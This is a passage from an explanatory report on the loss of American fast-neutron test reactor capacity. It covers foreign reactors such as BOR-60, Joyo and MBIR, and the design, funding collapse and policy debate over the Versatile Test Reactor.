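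*The Imperative of the Versatile Test Reactor for Nuclear Innovation* (Toth and Ryan, 2023), an Atlantic Council report, attributes both closures largely to funding. The report argues for a replacement and received financial support from Idaho National Laboratory, but its account of the closures fits the Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee's broader diagnosis. The committee found that the United States had no consistent long-term plan for nuclear research, which made its facilities hard to maintain and use, and warned that expensive facilities disappear when their funding is unsteady. Unlike Halden's owner, the federal government could have afforded to keep its reactors running, but it did not make them a priority.

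Some companies could tolerate the loss because the old test results were still available. GE-Hitachi told the committee in 2016 that it could proceed without new tests if regulators accepted the existing evidence from EBR-II, though it would have liked more. A company that had a new alloy, or wanted to expose a familiar steel to a higher radiation dose, had to seek a test reactor abroad.

### Sending samples abroad

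BOR-60, at Dimitrovgrad in Russia, became the most important of the foreign reactors. Researchers used it for the vanadium experiment and the Los Alamos discs, and to irradiate the HT-9 and 14YWT that Los Alamos tested in 2018. TerraPower also used it to expose HT-9 to high doses. In 2023, Idaho National Laboratory reported that the Department of Energy's fuel programme was working with the company to bring those samples to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state.

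Testing abroad was difficult even when it was possible. In 2016 TerraPower told the Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee that it relied on foreign test reactors and had faced significant delays, for technical and other reasons. Other potential users had trouble getting test time. Export controls on materials shipped to and from the reactors caused further delays. Users also had less information about their own tests. When Los Alamos published its results on the discs in 2017, TerraPower was still refining its estimates of the dose they had received and the temperature they had reached. Any error in those estimates would affect models fitted to the results.

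BOR-60 is also small. The committee listed its best fast-neutron position as 4.4 centimetres wide and 45 centimetres high, whereas fast-reactor developers wanted more than a metre of height and more than 10 litres of space. An American company could irradiate steel samples or short pins to a high dose in Russia, but it could not test a full-length fuel assembly there.

Toth and Ryan write that Russian facilities were all but inaccessible to American companies and researchers even before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That may describe the last years before the invasion, but the samples that reached Los Alamos show that Americans had some access for most of the preceding decade. They also conclude that the United States and its partners could no longer plausibly rely on Russia after the invasion. That seems right whatever the formal rules, because a test can take five years and the samples'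 owner needs to get them back at the end.

France's Phénix, a sodium-cooled reactor that also produced electricity, was the main western alternative. American and French researchers put samples of structural materials in it for a joint experiment called MATRIX. Phénix stopped producing power in 2009 and is now being dismantled. Access ended because the reactor reached the end of its life and France had no successor ready, not because of politics. In 2023, the Department of Energy's fuel programme was still trying to retrieve the samples. Storage doesn't change the dose a sample has received, so the results may still be valuable, but it is too late for them to guide a second round of tests in the same reactor.

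Japan's Joyo reactor would be the easiest to use politically. Its fast flux is about the same as BOR-60's and, by the committee's figures, it has 21 test positions inside the core, compared with 15 in BOR-60. But it has not run since 2007, when an incident at an irradiation test facility damaged equipment.

By 2023, Idaho National Laboratory was calling the development of innovative fast-reactor fuel "encumbered" because the United States had no fast test reactor and no access to one abroad. Many developers had based their first designs largely on older materials.

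### Russia, China and Japan in late 2026

American advocates of a new test reactor have often exaggerated slightly by calling Russia's BOR-60 the only fast-neutron test reactor in the world. The claim appears in an American Nuclear Society report quoted by Edsinger and colleagues, and in Reuters Events' 2021 article *US budget omission leaves VTR proponents rushing to defend tech*. Toth and Ryan count India as having a dedicated facility too, and in 2023 they reported that China was converting its small experimental fast reactor, which Russia had helped to build, to test fuels and materials for future Chinese reactors. Neither reactor helps American developers much. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee suggested asking Russia and India whether American companies could use their reactors, depending on the new administration's policy, but asking Russia now looks much less realistic.

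BOR-60 has run since the late 1960s and was still operating in November 2026, according to Soha's *Siêu lò hạt nhân MBIR của Nga*, a Vietnamese news report. It is due to close once MBIR, a 150-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor on the same site, takes over. MBIR has room for separate test loops containing other coolants. Its backers told IGORR (2021), a research-reactor conference, that users could start a test in BOR-60 and finish it in MBIR. They had checked that samples could move between the two, so Russia should avoid a gap like the one that followed Phénix's closure.

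MBIR is late, however. In 2021 Reuters Events gave its start date as 2025. By January 2026 it was 80 per cent complete and due to start in 2028, according to Businessnovinite.bg's *Най-мощният изследователски реактор в света е пред завършване*. A later report, Dir.bg's *Китайски учени ще участват в изследванията на руския реактор МБИР*, gives 2027. The 2027 date looks optimistic, since workers were still installing the main equipment in November 2026, according to Юрьева's *Лихачев осмотрел стройплощадку реактора МБИР в Димитровграде*.

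Russia is meanwhile recruiting users for MBIR. More than 80 experts from 35 organisations attended a planning meeting in Moscow in May 2026. Business News This Week's *IRC MBIR Advisory Board Committee on Materials and Fuel Research* names China, Vietnam, Brazil, Uzbekistan, Tunisia and Jordan among the countries represented, but no western country. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has since agreed to take part in MBIR's research, including work on reactors driven by particle accelerators. If MBIR starts in 2028, these countries could have high-dose results in the early 2030s. American developers would probably have to rely on their allies or their own new reactors.

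The nearest prospect among allied countries is Joyo, but its restart has been postponed twice. Ibaraki Prefecture and the town of Oarai consented to the restart in September 2024, and the operator, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, began construction work to meet new safety standards. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, the agency aimed to restart Joyo in the middle of fiscal year 2026. The agency still gave that date in February 2026, but postponed the restart again two months later, after Japan's nuclear regulator asked for detailed geological and other data about the work to strengthen the site against earthquakes. Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* reported that the agency would announce a new date at the end of 2026 or later.

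Joyo will also have other work when it restarts. Japan plans to use the reactor to demonstrate production of actinium-225, an isotope for treating cancer, and to support the country's own fast-reactor research. Woolstenhulme and colleagues expected a restart to ease the shortage for American programmes but probably not to meet all their needs. American researchers have already begun preparing for it. Kim and colleagues chose 450 °C for their ion-beam tests partly because that temperature was relevant to a neutron test planned in Joyo, which must now wait for the reactor's new restart date.

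## What was the Versatile Test Reactor, and how did it lose its funding?

In 2018 the US Department of Energy began a programme to build the Versatile Test Reactor (VTR), a fast-neutron test reactor. Two years later it still hoped to finish by the end of 2026. Had it met that schedule, American developers would not be waiting for Joyo. Congress provided about $210 million over four years, mostly for planning and early design. It then stopped funding the programme, and construction never began.

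### A power reactor without a turbine

The VTR would have produced about 300 megawatts of heat, twelve times as much as Halden. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision for the Final Versatile Test Reactor Environmental Impact Statement* (2022), in which the department chose a design and a site, describes a core in a pool of liquid sodium. The department adapted this design from PRISM, a small power reactor that GE Hitachi had developed from Experimental Breeder Reactor II. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had reviewed PRISM before anyone applied to build it and found "no obvious impediments" to licensing it.

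The reactor would not have generated electricity, so ten large heat exchangers would have released its heat into the air. A backup system would have cooled the outside of the reactor vessel with air rising naturally through four chimneys, each about 30 metres tall. Neither system would have used water, which reacts violently with sodium.

The core would have held 66 fuel assemblies, each a bundle of 217 thin pins. Reflector assemblies around them would have sent escaping neutrons back towards the fuel. The department wanted a flux of at least 4 × 10¹⁵ neutrons per square centimetre per second, about four times the peak fast flux in the High Flux Isotope Reactor at Oak Ridge.

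Openings in the reactor's cover at six fixed positions would have let researchers connect instruments and take measurements during operation, as they did at Halden. One of these positions could also have held a "rabbit", a device for moving small samples in and out while the reactor ran. Samples without instruments could have gone in many other places, either inside a fuel assembly or in place of one.

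The designers also planned cartridge loops, which are sealed tubes with their own coolant. Lead, molten salt or helium could flow past a sample in a loop while sodium cooled the rest of the core.

### How an experiment would have run

A company or university could have made its own samples or asked the department to make them. Project staff would then have checked the test's design, because anything placed in the core can affect the whole reactor.

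The department planned to run the VTR for 100 days at a time, then stop for 20 days to refuel it and change experiments, Judith Perera reported in the trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International*. That schedule gives about 300 days of operation a year, which is what Youinou assumed for a dedicated fast test reactor. At Youinou's highest damage rate, a steel sample would reach 100 dpa after about six runs. Samples away from the most intense part of the core would take longer.

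Operators would then have moved the sample to the Hot Fuel Examination Facility, an existing building next to the Idaho site. Its hot cells can protect samples that would degrade or catch fire in air. Oak Ridge, the other candidate site, had no hot cell filled with inert gas, so the department would have had to build one. The Oak Ridge site also bordered wetlands and had more people living nearby.

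The department expected Idaho's existing buildings to need only minor changes. That looks optimistic, given the Edsinger committee's concern about the state of Idaho's hot cells.

### Plutonium for the fuel

The first core would have used a metal alloy of 70 per cent uranium, 20 per cent plutonium and 10 per cent zirconium by weight. Frank von Hippel explains in *Fissile material programs in the US budgets for 2022 and 2023* that plutonium releases more neutrons than uranium-235 when fast neutrons split it. This would leave more neutrons for experiments.

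The reactor would have needed 0.4 to 0.54 tonnes of plutonium a year. Over 60 years, the total could have reached 34 tonnes, including material lost as waste during manufacture. The department intended to use plutonium that the United States no longer needed for national security, including the cores of dismantled warheads. It believed it had enough, but had identified possible European suppliers in case it could not use the American stock.

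Von Hippel points out that 34 tonnes is also the amount of weapons plutonium that the United States declared surplus in 2000, in parallel with Russia. The VTR could have used material that the department was otherwise considering diluting and burying in New Mexico.

Opponents saw this as a drawback. SRS Watch, a group that monitors the department's Savannah River Site in South Carolina, argued in *DOE Belatedly Admits it Stiffed Congress on Plan for Versatile Test Reactor* (2023) that using plutonium fuel created a proliferation risk and that waste from making the fuel would strain the New Mexico repository. The department said it would not separate plutonium from the VTR's spent fuel. That reduces the proliferation concern but doesn't remove it, because workers would still have handled large amounts of plutonium when making new fuel.

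The department never settled where to make the fuel, though it was considering Idaho, Savannah River or both. It also had not decided how to purify the plutonium. The reactor would have discharged up to 45 spent fuel assemblies a year, and the country had no permanent repository for them. In August 2022 the department was still discussing with Idaho how to manage the VTR's spent fuel after 1 January 2035.

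### The law and the approvals

Congress ordered the department to build the reactor and later refused to pay for it. American budget procedure allows this, because Congress uses authorisation acts to set up programmes and separate annual appropriations acts to provide the money.

Congress first told the Department of Energy to assess whether the country needed a fast-neutron source, and to finish building one by the end of 2025 "to the maximum extent practicable", in the Nuclear Energy Innovation Capabilities Act of 2017. The Energy Act of 2020 authorised full funding for the VTR and moved the completion date to 2026.

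The Department of Energy approves large projects in stages called Critical Decisions. The VTR passed Critical Decision 0, which confirmed that the country needed it, in February 2019. It passed Critical Decision 1 in September 2020, after a review of the conceptual design, schedule and alternatives. The department estimated the cost at between $2.6 billion and $5.8 billion, so it could not yet give Congress a firm figure. The reactor would have needed further approvals before construction.

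The contractor that runs Idaho National Laboratory looked for companies to design and build the reactor. GE Hitachi and TerraPower announced a joint effort in January 2020, and that August the contractor opened negotiations with a team led by Bechtel.

The department published a draft environmental impact statement in December 2020 and the final version on 13 May 2022, according to Nuclear News' *DOE releases Final EIS for one-of-a-kind Versatile Test Reactor* (2022). By then Congress had refused to fund the project for that year. The department announced its decision to build in Idaho on 27 July in *DOE Selects Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactor Design for Versatile Test Reactor in Idaho* (2022), and acknowledged that the reactor still depended on money from Congress.

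By this time, the VTR could no longer meet its 2026 deadline. The department expected construction to take 51 months, so work that began on the first day of 2023 would have ended in spring 2027. Construction could not have started that soon because the detailed design was unfinished. Even with full funding, the VTR would probably have been several years late.

### What Congress provided

The table gives the VTR's funding in millions of dollars. A dash means that the sources named below it do not give a figure.

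| Fiscal year | Department's request | House | Senate | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | – | – | 35 |
| 2019 | – | – | – | 65 |
| 2020 | – | – | – | 65 |
| 2021 | 295 | 65 | 25 | 45 |
| 2022 | 145 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 45 | – | – | 0 |

Perera gives the enacted sums for 2018 to 2020 and the request for 2021. The House and Senate figures for 2021 come from S&P Global (2021). The 2022 request and final figure are in the explanatory statement to U.S. Congress' *Division D- Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2022*, and Perera reports that both chambers had proposed no funding. For 2023, von Hippel gives the request, and SRS Watch quotes a National Academies report as saying that Congress provided no money.

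When Congress stopped funding the Versatile Test Reactor, it had provided less than a tenth of even the lowest cost estimate, mostly for preparation. Only $2 million of the $45 million for 2021 was for the capital project. Spending was about to rise sharply, as the Department of Energy wanted $90 million for the capital project in 2022.

The House passed its 2022 bill in July 2021, and the Senate Appropriations Committee approved its own version a week later, by 25 votes to 5. Neither version funded the VTR, so the project's supporters had months of warning, and its defeat was not a last-minute compromise between the two chambers. President Biden signed the final act on 15 March 2022, according to *Energy and Water Development*, a Congressional Research Service report (Holt, Clark and Normand, 2022).

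Congress raised the department's nuclear energy budget by $147 million that year, to about $1.65 billion, so it was not cutting nuclear research in general. It gave early-stage work on future demonstration reactors $65 million more than the department had requested. It reduced annual funding for the two main demonstration reactors, but a separate infrastructure law had provided more than $5 billion for a new office for clean-energy demonstrations.

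### Stated reasons and likely ones

Perera reports that senators worried about the VTR's cost, and that Congress told the department in the 2021 budget to turn the project into a public-private partnership.

She writes that the House and Senate gave no reason for providing no money for 2022. They also didn't say whether the project could continue on money left over from earlier years. Randy Weber, a Texas congressman who supported the reactor, complained on the House floor that the bill contained "no funds, zero, zip, zilch, nada" for it.

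Any explanation of the 2022 decision is therefore an inference. Von Hippel, a critic of the project, suggests that companies showed too little interest and that the VTR seemed redundant beside Natrium, TerraPower's planned sodium-cooled power reactor in Wyoming. The department had committed up to $2 billion to Natrium. Perera also writes that Congress was reluctant to fund two apparently similar projects, but she doesn't quote a committee saying so. The department argued that the two reactors had different purposes and that a single reactor would do both jobs badly.

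The Biden administration may have weakened its own case for the VTR by proposing, in its 2022 request, to design and build it after Natrium. This was a sensible way to reduce technical risk, because the VTR project could learn from Natrium and use some of the same specialists, but it also gave Congress a reason to think that the VTR could wait.

Cost is the best-supported explanation, because senators had already raised it. The lowest estimate, spread evenly over five years, comes to $520 million a year, nearly a third of the department's nuclear energy budget for 2022. The highest comes to $1.16 billion a year, or about 70 per cent of that budget.

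To build the VTR, Congress would have had to increase the nuclear energy budget sharply or take money from other reactor research. An Atlantic Council article quoted by Perera argued that the VTR's cost was small compared with the department's whole budget. That comparison is misleading because almost two-thirds of the budget went to nuclear weapons, naval reactors, clean-up and other defence work.

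### The missing funding plan

A public-private partnership might have reduced the cost to taxpayers. In the 2021 budget, Congress required the department to submit a plan for one by late January 2021. SRS Watch asked for a copy that July under the Freedom of Information Act and repeated the request in December. The department replied on 2 May 2023 that its Office of Nuclear Energy had searched its files and found no such document.

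SRS Watch treats this as an admission that the plan did not exist. The reply covers only documents dated up to 17 March 2022, when the search began. That was more than a year after the deadline and two days after President Biden signed the act that left the VTR without money, so any plan the department wrote later would have come too late to influence the 2022 decision.

The department had found companies willing to help build the reactor, but it also needed corporate investors to pay for it. They would have had little to gain, because the VTR would have sold no electricity and its income from experiments was uncertain. Halden had struggled with uncertain income from experiments too, and the VTR would probably have had the same problem on a larger scale.

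The Atlantic Council article suggested that allied countries might contribute to the Versatile Test Reactor's costs in return for testing their own fuels. This would have resembled Halden's joint programme, whose members had not covered Halden's costs, which were much lower.

It is unclear how much the missing plan affected the 2022 decision, and no committee is known to have cited it as a reason. But Congress had asked how the department would share the cost, and the department apparently gave no answer before requesting another $145 million.

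### The project on hold

The team had hoped to continue through 2022. Instead, it stopped work and the project entered a "temporary hold phase", according to the *March 2022 Monthly Status Report for the Versatile Test Reactor* (Fanning, 2022). Managers cancelled new tasks and told staff to archive everything by the end of April. Money left over from earlier years paid for the remaining work, including graduate students' expenses.

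Some of the work stopped just as it was moving from planning to building. The team had been about to clear ground in Idaho, had drafted plans for drilling to investigate the soil and rock, and had begun building prototypes of equipment for making the fuel. For an experiment on how coolant enters the core, staff completed or cancelled the remaining orders and stored the delivered parts.

The team quickly finished tests of how coolant flows through a full-length fuel assembly, but dropped the more detailed measurements of individual sections. It also completed papers on the reactor's design and safety.

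Tom O'Connor, the department's director for the project, wrote in the same report that he was "extremely disappointed" but confident that Congress would restore the money. He said the project would not have to repeat the Critical Decisions it had already passed. The administration requested $45 million for 2023, less than a third of its previous request. O'Connor planned to use the money mainly for studies of the fuel supply, surveys of the site and tests of risky components. He also wanted to look for ways to work with Natrium.

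Congress gave the VTR nothing in 2023 either. In 2021, the House science committee had proposed $95 million for the reactor in a separate spending package, but by March 2022 the project was relying on leftover funds, so this money had not arrived in time to prevent the shutdown.

### Unfunded, but not formally cancelled

In the August 2022 decision, the department rejected a commenter's claim that the VTR had been "terminated". It acknowledged that Congress had provided no money for that year, but pointed out that the Energy Act of 2020 still authorised the project. The National Academies report, published in April 2023, described the VTR as "in standby status". SRS Watch objected to this phrase and called the project dead.

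The department was legally right, since neither it nor Congress had formally cancelled the VTR. But Congress had stopped funding the project and its team had stopped work, so SRS Watch was closer to the truth in practice. The project's status appears not to have changed by late 2026.

A new team could reuse the conceptual design, the archived research and much of the environmental review. It would have to update the 2020 cost range, replace the engineers who had left, and decide where to make the fuel. Even if construction could start at the beginning of 2027, it would take 51 months and finish in spring 2031.

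## Was the Versatile Test Reactor needed?

American companies could design their first fast reactors without the VTR, and some of them said so before the project began. The better argument for the VTR was that any later reactors would need improved fuels and longer-lasting steels. Supporters often failed to separate this argument from the claim that the first reactors needed the VTR, which was easy for critics to rebut.

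The full case for the VTR has four premises:

1. Fast-reactor developers will need new data from fast-neutron tests.
2. Existing American reactors cannot supply those data.
3. Developers cannot depend on foreign reactors.
4. A shared public reactor is the best remedy.

The most persistent critic was Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Von Hippel and Lyman (2020) argued against the project in *No Need for DOE's Costly 'Versatile Test Reactor'*, published in a nuclear trade weekly.

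### What the advisory committee heard

In July 2016 the Department of Energy asked the Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee to assess the need for a new test reactor. The department wanted to know whether likely users had enough demand, beyond what accessible facilities could meet, to justify starting a project.

The committee invited 23 organisations to a meeting at Argonne National Laboratory that October. It chose companies that had already told the department they were interested in using a test reactor, so the sample favoured a new reactor. Nine organisations sent speakers. Most of the invited government agencies did not reply, and the Navy's reactor programme attended but declined to present.

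The companies that came all wanted better measurements during a test, but their other requests differed. General Atomics, which was designing a helium-cooled fast reactor, wanted to test 10 to 30 capsules a year, most of them for 3 to 12 months, at temperatures of 1,000 to 1,800 °C. Start-ups such as Oklo preferred a fast reactor because it would produce radiation damage in their samples sooner. Companies working on fuel for water-cooled reactors wanted more space than the ATR or HFIR could offer.

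However, AREVA, GE-Hitachi, TerraPower and Terrestrial Energy told the Nuclear Energy Advisory Committee that a new test reactor was not essential to bringing their designs to market. Terrestrial Energy thought it could do any materials testing in its own first prototype. GE-Hitachi and TerraPower later joined the effort to build the VTR and had good reason to praise it, so their earlier statements carry some weight.

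The committee also wrote to 31 organisations in 24 countries, and 18 had replied by December. France, South Korea and China were interested in taking part, while Argentina, Brazil and Poland were not. Nobody made a binding offer of money, and the committee advised the department to base its decision on American needs alone.

The committee's draft report of December 2016 cautiously recommended that the department prepare a mission-need document, the first formal step in a large project, and discuss in it whether the country needed a new fast test reactor. The committee had not compared a test reactor with a demonstration reactor, which shows that a new design works, and it doubted that federal money would cover both. It also noted that two of the main advanced designs, gas-cooled and molten-salt reactors, use thermal neutrons, so their developers could test fuels and materials in thermal reactors.

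The Department of Energy (2022) was less cautious, stating by May 2022 that it had determined the need for a fast test reactor. Jordi Roglans-Ribas, the VTR's acting project manager, wrote in the American Nuclear Society's *Setting the record straight on the Versatile Test Reactor* that the committee had found strong support among developers, federal agencies, national laboratories and university researchers. The draft supports this for developers, but most agencies had not answered and no universities were on the invitation list.

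More seriously, the committee asked companies what they would like without asking what they would pay. Physics Today's *Idaho project tests the limits of DOE aid to advanced reactors* reports that Senate appropriators worried about the lack of private commitments. It also notes that the government has long built and run its test reactors itself. A company might refuse to finance a reactor that its competitors could also use, even if the reactor would be valuable to the industry. But without private commitments, the size of the demand is unknown.

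Congress funded the reactor before it was clear whether it was needed. Lyman (2018), in *The Versatile Test Reactor Debate*, complained that Congress had provided $35 million for 2018 when the Department of Energy had asked for $10 million. He also complained that the House had voted to authorise nearly $2 billion before the department had worked out the cost, the schedule or the need. He overlooked the committee's review of the need, but that review had left the main question open.

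### Cheaper neutrons from existing reactors

Lyman (2019), in *There are Faster, Cheaper, Safer and More Reliable Alternatives*, proposed putting neutron filters, and possibly a different fuel, in the ATR or HFIR. He cited a 2009 department assessment suggesting that this would cost about $100 million in 2019 dollars and take seven years. Another department study estimated that a new fast reactor would take 10 to 13 years.

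He also found that the department's mission-need statement listed a required damage rate of at least 30 dpa a year, although the developers in the user survey it cited had asked for only 20. Lyman wrote that HFIR could provide about 20 with a filter. Woolstenhulme and colleagues' more recent flux estimate implies only about 12.

The table adds the time needed to prepare each reactor to the time a sample would spend in it:

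| Option | Years until ready | Damage rate (dpa per year) | Total years to 100 dpa | Total years to 200 dpa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered HFIR, Lyman's rate | 7 | 20 | 12 | 17 |
| Filtered HFIR, more recent estimate | 7 | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| VTR | 10–13 | 30 | 13–16 | 17–20 |

On Lyman's figures, a filtered HFIR would reach 100 dpa sooner than the VTR and 200 dpa at least as soon. He also expected the VTR to need a few years of operation before users could rely on it. At the lower damage rate, HFIR has no clear advantage at 100 dpa and is slower to reach 200. Later tests would favour the VTR much more, because the preparation is needed only once. A second test to 200 dpa would take about 17 years in HFIR and 7 in the VTR.

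Space is the bigger problem for Lyman's proposal. The best filtered position in HFIR may hold only one small capsule, whereas the VTR would have run at least ten experiments at once, according to Toth and Ryan. They add that in 2020 users had booked more than 90 per cent of the ATR's key test positions for the next five years or longer.

Toth and Ryan exaggerate in the other direction when they write that the VTR could finish a five-year cladding test in a few months. Five years in the ATR gives about 30 dpa. The VTR would take a year to reach that dose at the rate in the mission-need statement, or about seven months at Youinou's highest estimate.

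The government could also have tried to restart the Fast Flux Test Facility, which closed in 1992. A consulting firm estimated in 2007 that repairs and modifications would cost at least $500 million. Toth and Ryan object that the reactor had only about ten years of its expected life left, that workers had drained its sodium, and that it might not meet modern safety rules. These objections are serious, but the estimate was far below the VTR's cost, and the department would have needed a newer estimate to rule out a restart.

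If the country needed a new test reactor at all, Lyman preferred a thermal one that could produce fast neutrons when required. He quoted Westinghouse, a possible VTR user, as expecting water-cooled reactors to remain the backbone of the industry for decades. The reactor Lyman preferred could not have matched the VTR's fast flux, but Halden had closed the year before, and developers of water-reactor fuel needed a replacement. *The VTR will play a key role*, an Atlantic Council article by Baker, Gordon and colleagues (2021), says that the VTR could have tested accident-tolerant fuel too. It could have damaged cladding quickly, but it would not have replaced Halden's water loops.

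### Depending on other countries

Idaho National Laboratory, which led the VTR team, said foreign test facilities were not viable for American companies. That was an overstatement while TerraPower could still irradiate steel in Russia, but it was nearly true after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Other countries' plans have also gone badly. In 2016 the advisory committee reported that Japan was well placed for the next 30 years with its own test reactors, but the Joyo fast reactor was still shut down a decade later. Britain told the committee that it might want to use an American reactor in 2030 if France's Jules Horowitz Reactor could not provide enough fast neutrons. That reactor will not start before 2032. Events have strengthened the premise about foreign access more than any other premise.

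Instead of building its own reactor, the United States could have offered to pay Japan for guaranteed test space in Joyo, which would surely have cost much less than the VTR. Toth and Ryan themselves recommend looking for foreign alternatives if the VTR proves unaffordable. But American developers would again have relied on one old reactor whose owner had other priorities.

Some supporters argued more broadly that the VTR would serve national security. The American Nuclear Society's *The VTR is “crucial” for U.S. national security, Atlantic Council leaders contend* (2021) describes an article by Thomas Graham and Richard Mies, who wanted the United States to regain its lead in reactor design and fuel. Graham chaired Lightbridge, a fuel company that the advisory committee had consulted as a possible user. The committee agreed that a new test reactor would help the country influence nuclear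 safeguards abroad, but thought a demonstration reactor would too. The argument is therefore not a reason to build the VTR in addition to TerraPower's Natrium demonstration plant.

### Plutonium

Lyman objected to the VTR's fuel because a thief or a terrorist could use its plutonium in a weapon. In 2018 he asked the department to spend some of the extra money from Congress on assessing the proliferation and terrorism risks.

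Toth and Ryan reply that the United States has managed plutonium safely for decades, and that plutonium allows a smaller core with more room for experiments. They are right about the engineering advantage, but a good record does not show that a new fuel line handling about half a tonne of plutonium a year would be secure. The department could have avoided most of this risk by accepting a larger or less capable reactor with uranium fuel.

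SRS Watch (2022) also questioned the department's belief that it had enough plutonium for the VTR and its other projects.

### Natrium as the test reactor

In *It's time to cancel the Versatile Test Reactor* (The Hill, July 2021), Lyman proposed that Natrium serve as both a demonstration reactor and a test reactor. He asked why taxpayers should pay the same companies to build two nearly identical fast reactors at once. GE-Hitachi had offered the department a dual-purpose reactor a few years earlier. Lyman thought a combined project would save billions of dollars and let experiments start years sooner.

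Ted Nordhaus and Adam Stein replied that September in *Arguments against the Versatile Test Reactor undermine America’s climate future* (2021), published in The Hill. Both worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which promotes technological solutions to environmental problems. They argued that Lyman's plan would defeat the purpose of Natrium, a commercial power station, by turning it into a small science experiment. Private investors were paying much of Natrium's cost and expected it to sell electricity.

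Lyman had not proposed making Natrium smaller, and Nordhaus and Stein do not explain why adding experiments would require a smaller reactor. Their stronger point is that he recommended Natrium for testing in the same article where he called its design seriously flawed, though he could answer that one such reactor is better than two. They also attribute his position to long-standing hostility to nuclear energy. That does not answer his argument, and Lyman (2018) had said in *The "Versatile Fast Neutron Source"* that his organisation supported federal research on accident-tolerant fuel.

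The VTR's own team gave better reasons. Roglans-Ribas wrote that no single reactor could excel as both a test reactor and a demonstration plant, because the first is designed to produce neutrons and the second to produce electricity. Toth and Ryan give more specific reasons. Experimenters want frequent shutdowns to change samples, and the VTR would have stopped every 100 days, while a power company wants to run for a year or more without a break. The VTR's fuel would have had a high power density and needed frequent replacement. TerraPower would also have been reluctant to share test data from its own plant with competitors.

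These differences meant Natrium could not have replaced the VTR, but it might have held some samples. France's Phénix produced electricity and also irradiated American steel. The advisory committee had also said designers could give a demonstration reactor some test positions, though it would typically lack a test reactor's flexibility. Lyman asked the department to at least study the idea. By his account, VTR officials were not considering it, which was hard to defend when Congress was already reluctant to pay for both reactors.

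### Too late for the first reactors

The VTR also could not have supplied high-dose data in time for Natrium's first core. In October 2020 the department chose TerraPower for a demonstration that Congress wanted running within seven years, by late 2027. The VTR was due at the end of 2026. Even if both projects had been on time, a steel sample in the VTR would not have reached 100 dpa until about 2030, and technicians would still have had to examine it.

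The gap then widened. In its 2022 budget request, the department put the VTR behind Natrium and said it might not decide whether to build the reactor until late 2027. Lyman expected research to start in the mid-2030s. Toth and Ryan report that the project team's revised schedule put completion between 2032 and 2034. On that schedule, the first 100 dpa samples would have come out between about 2035 and 2037.

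Lyman concluded that the VTR would probably be obsolete before it started. He quoted William Magwood, head of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, who had said that technologies that took longer than about a decade to reach the market might not matter for the energy transition. Roglans-Ribas also quoted Magwood, who had praised the VTR as a sign that the country was planning more than ten years ahead. The quotations are compatible, since the VTR could be too late to help with the energy transition but still be useful for other purposes.

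Roglans-Ribas accepted that some demonstrations might start before the VTR. The VTR would have run for 60 years and helped developers improve their designs throughout that time. According to Toth and Ryan, TerraPower never intended to rely on the VTR to reach the market, but it would eventually need fast-neutron tests to run its fuel to higher burnup in cladding that could withstand a higher dose.

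Thermal test reactors are a good precedent for this. Toth and Ryan credit them with helping to double the burnup of American power-station fuel over a few decades, long after the first plants had opened, and with raising the share of time that plants are available from about 60 per cent to more than 90 per cent. The burnup example is stronger because availability also depends on maintenance and refuelling speed.

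But the thermal test reactors had a large fleet to improve. If nobody builds fast reactors after the first demonstrations, 60 years of testing would have few customers. The National Interest's *Are Washington's 'Advanced' Reactors a Nuclear Waste?* (2019) urged Congress to examine the reasons for a fast-reactor programme before proceeding. Those reasons matter more to the VTR's value than any dispute about filters or damage rates.

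The 60-year argument also weakens the case for hurrying. If the VTR's main purpose was to improve later reactors, Congress could have waited to see whether Natrium worked. But Toth and Ryan estimate that the remaining design work would take six years and about $900 million, before the 51 months of construction. If Congress had restarted the project in 2030, after a successful demonstration, the first 100 dpa samples would not have come out until about 2044.

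The most reasonable course was probably to continue the design while TerraPower built Natrium, and to decide later whether to build the test reactor. The Biden administration proposed roughly this for 2022, so Congress rejected the cheaper preparatory stage as well as the expensive reactor. Whether $900 million was a fair price for keeping the option open depends on how likely a fleet of fast reactors was, and neither side offered an estimate.

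### What happened without it

Developers kept working after the VTR project stopped, as the companies had told the advisory committee they could. This supports Lyman's argument about the first reactors. But by 2023 Idaho National Laboratory was reporting slow progress on new fuels, as the VTR's supporters had predicted. The laboratory was not a neutral source, because it would have hosted the reactor.

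The cheaper alternative is not available either. If work had started in 2019, when Lyman recommended filters, a seven-year project would have finished in 2026. Idaho's most ambitious version, with booster fuel, was still a design in March 2024. Congress saved the cost of the VTR but did not put a comparable effort into the substitute proposed by Lyman, the reactor's leading critic.

The lack of the VTR has so far mainly affected developers who want to use a new alloy or run a known fuel beyond the limits of the old experiments. Baker and colleagues warned that without the reactor, the next generation of American nuclear technology could be its last. Nothing since 2021 supports that warning, but it would take decades to test.

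## How does missing test capacity limit what an applicant can show?

A company that cannot find a suitable test reactor may still apply for a licence. The lack of testing could affect its application in five ways:

1. The regulator may approve a fuel only within the range already tested.
2. The applicant may extend its models beyond the data and add a safety margin to cover the uncertainty.
3. The designer may choose a fuel because old experiments already cover it.
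4. The application or its approval may come later.
5. Testing may move into a commercial power station, through lead test assemblies, surveillance of fuel in service, or conditions on the licence.

Recent American applications include examples of all five, but a lack of test capacity is seldom the only cause. Refusals are a poor measure of the problem because companies mostly ask for what they can already prove. A better measure is what applicants left out of their requests and whether another test reactor would have let them include it.

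### Natrium's first fuel

In January 2023, TerraPower (2023) sent the NRC a topical report on the fuel for its Natrium reactor. The company wanted the NRC to agree that its methods, its use of old data and its planned tests would be enough to qualify the fuel. Many of the tests were still to come.

TerraPower describes the first fuel, Type 1, as "intentionally modeled after" metallic fuels that worked in Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) and the Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF). The pin's main features solve problems that researchers found in earlier metallic fuels.

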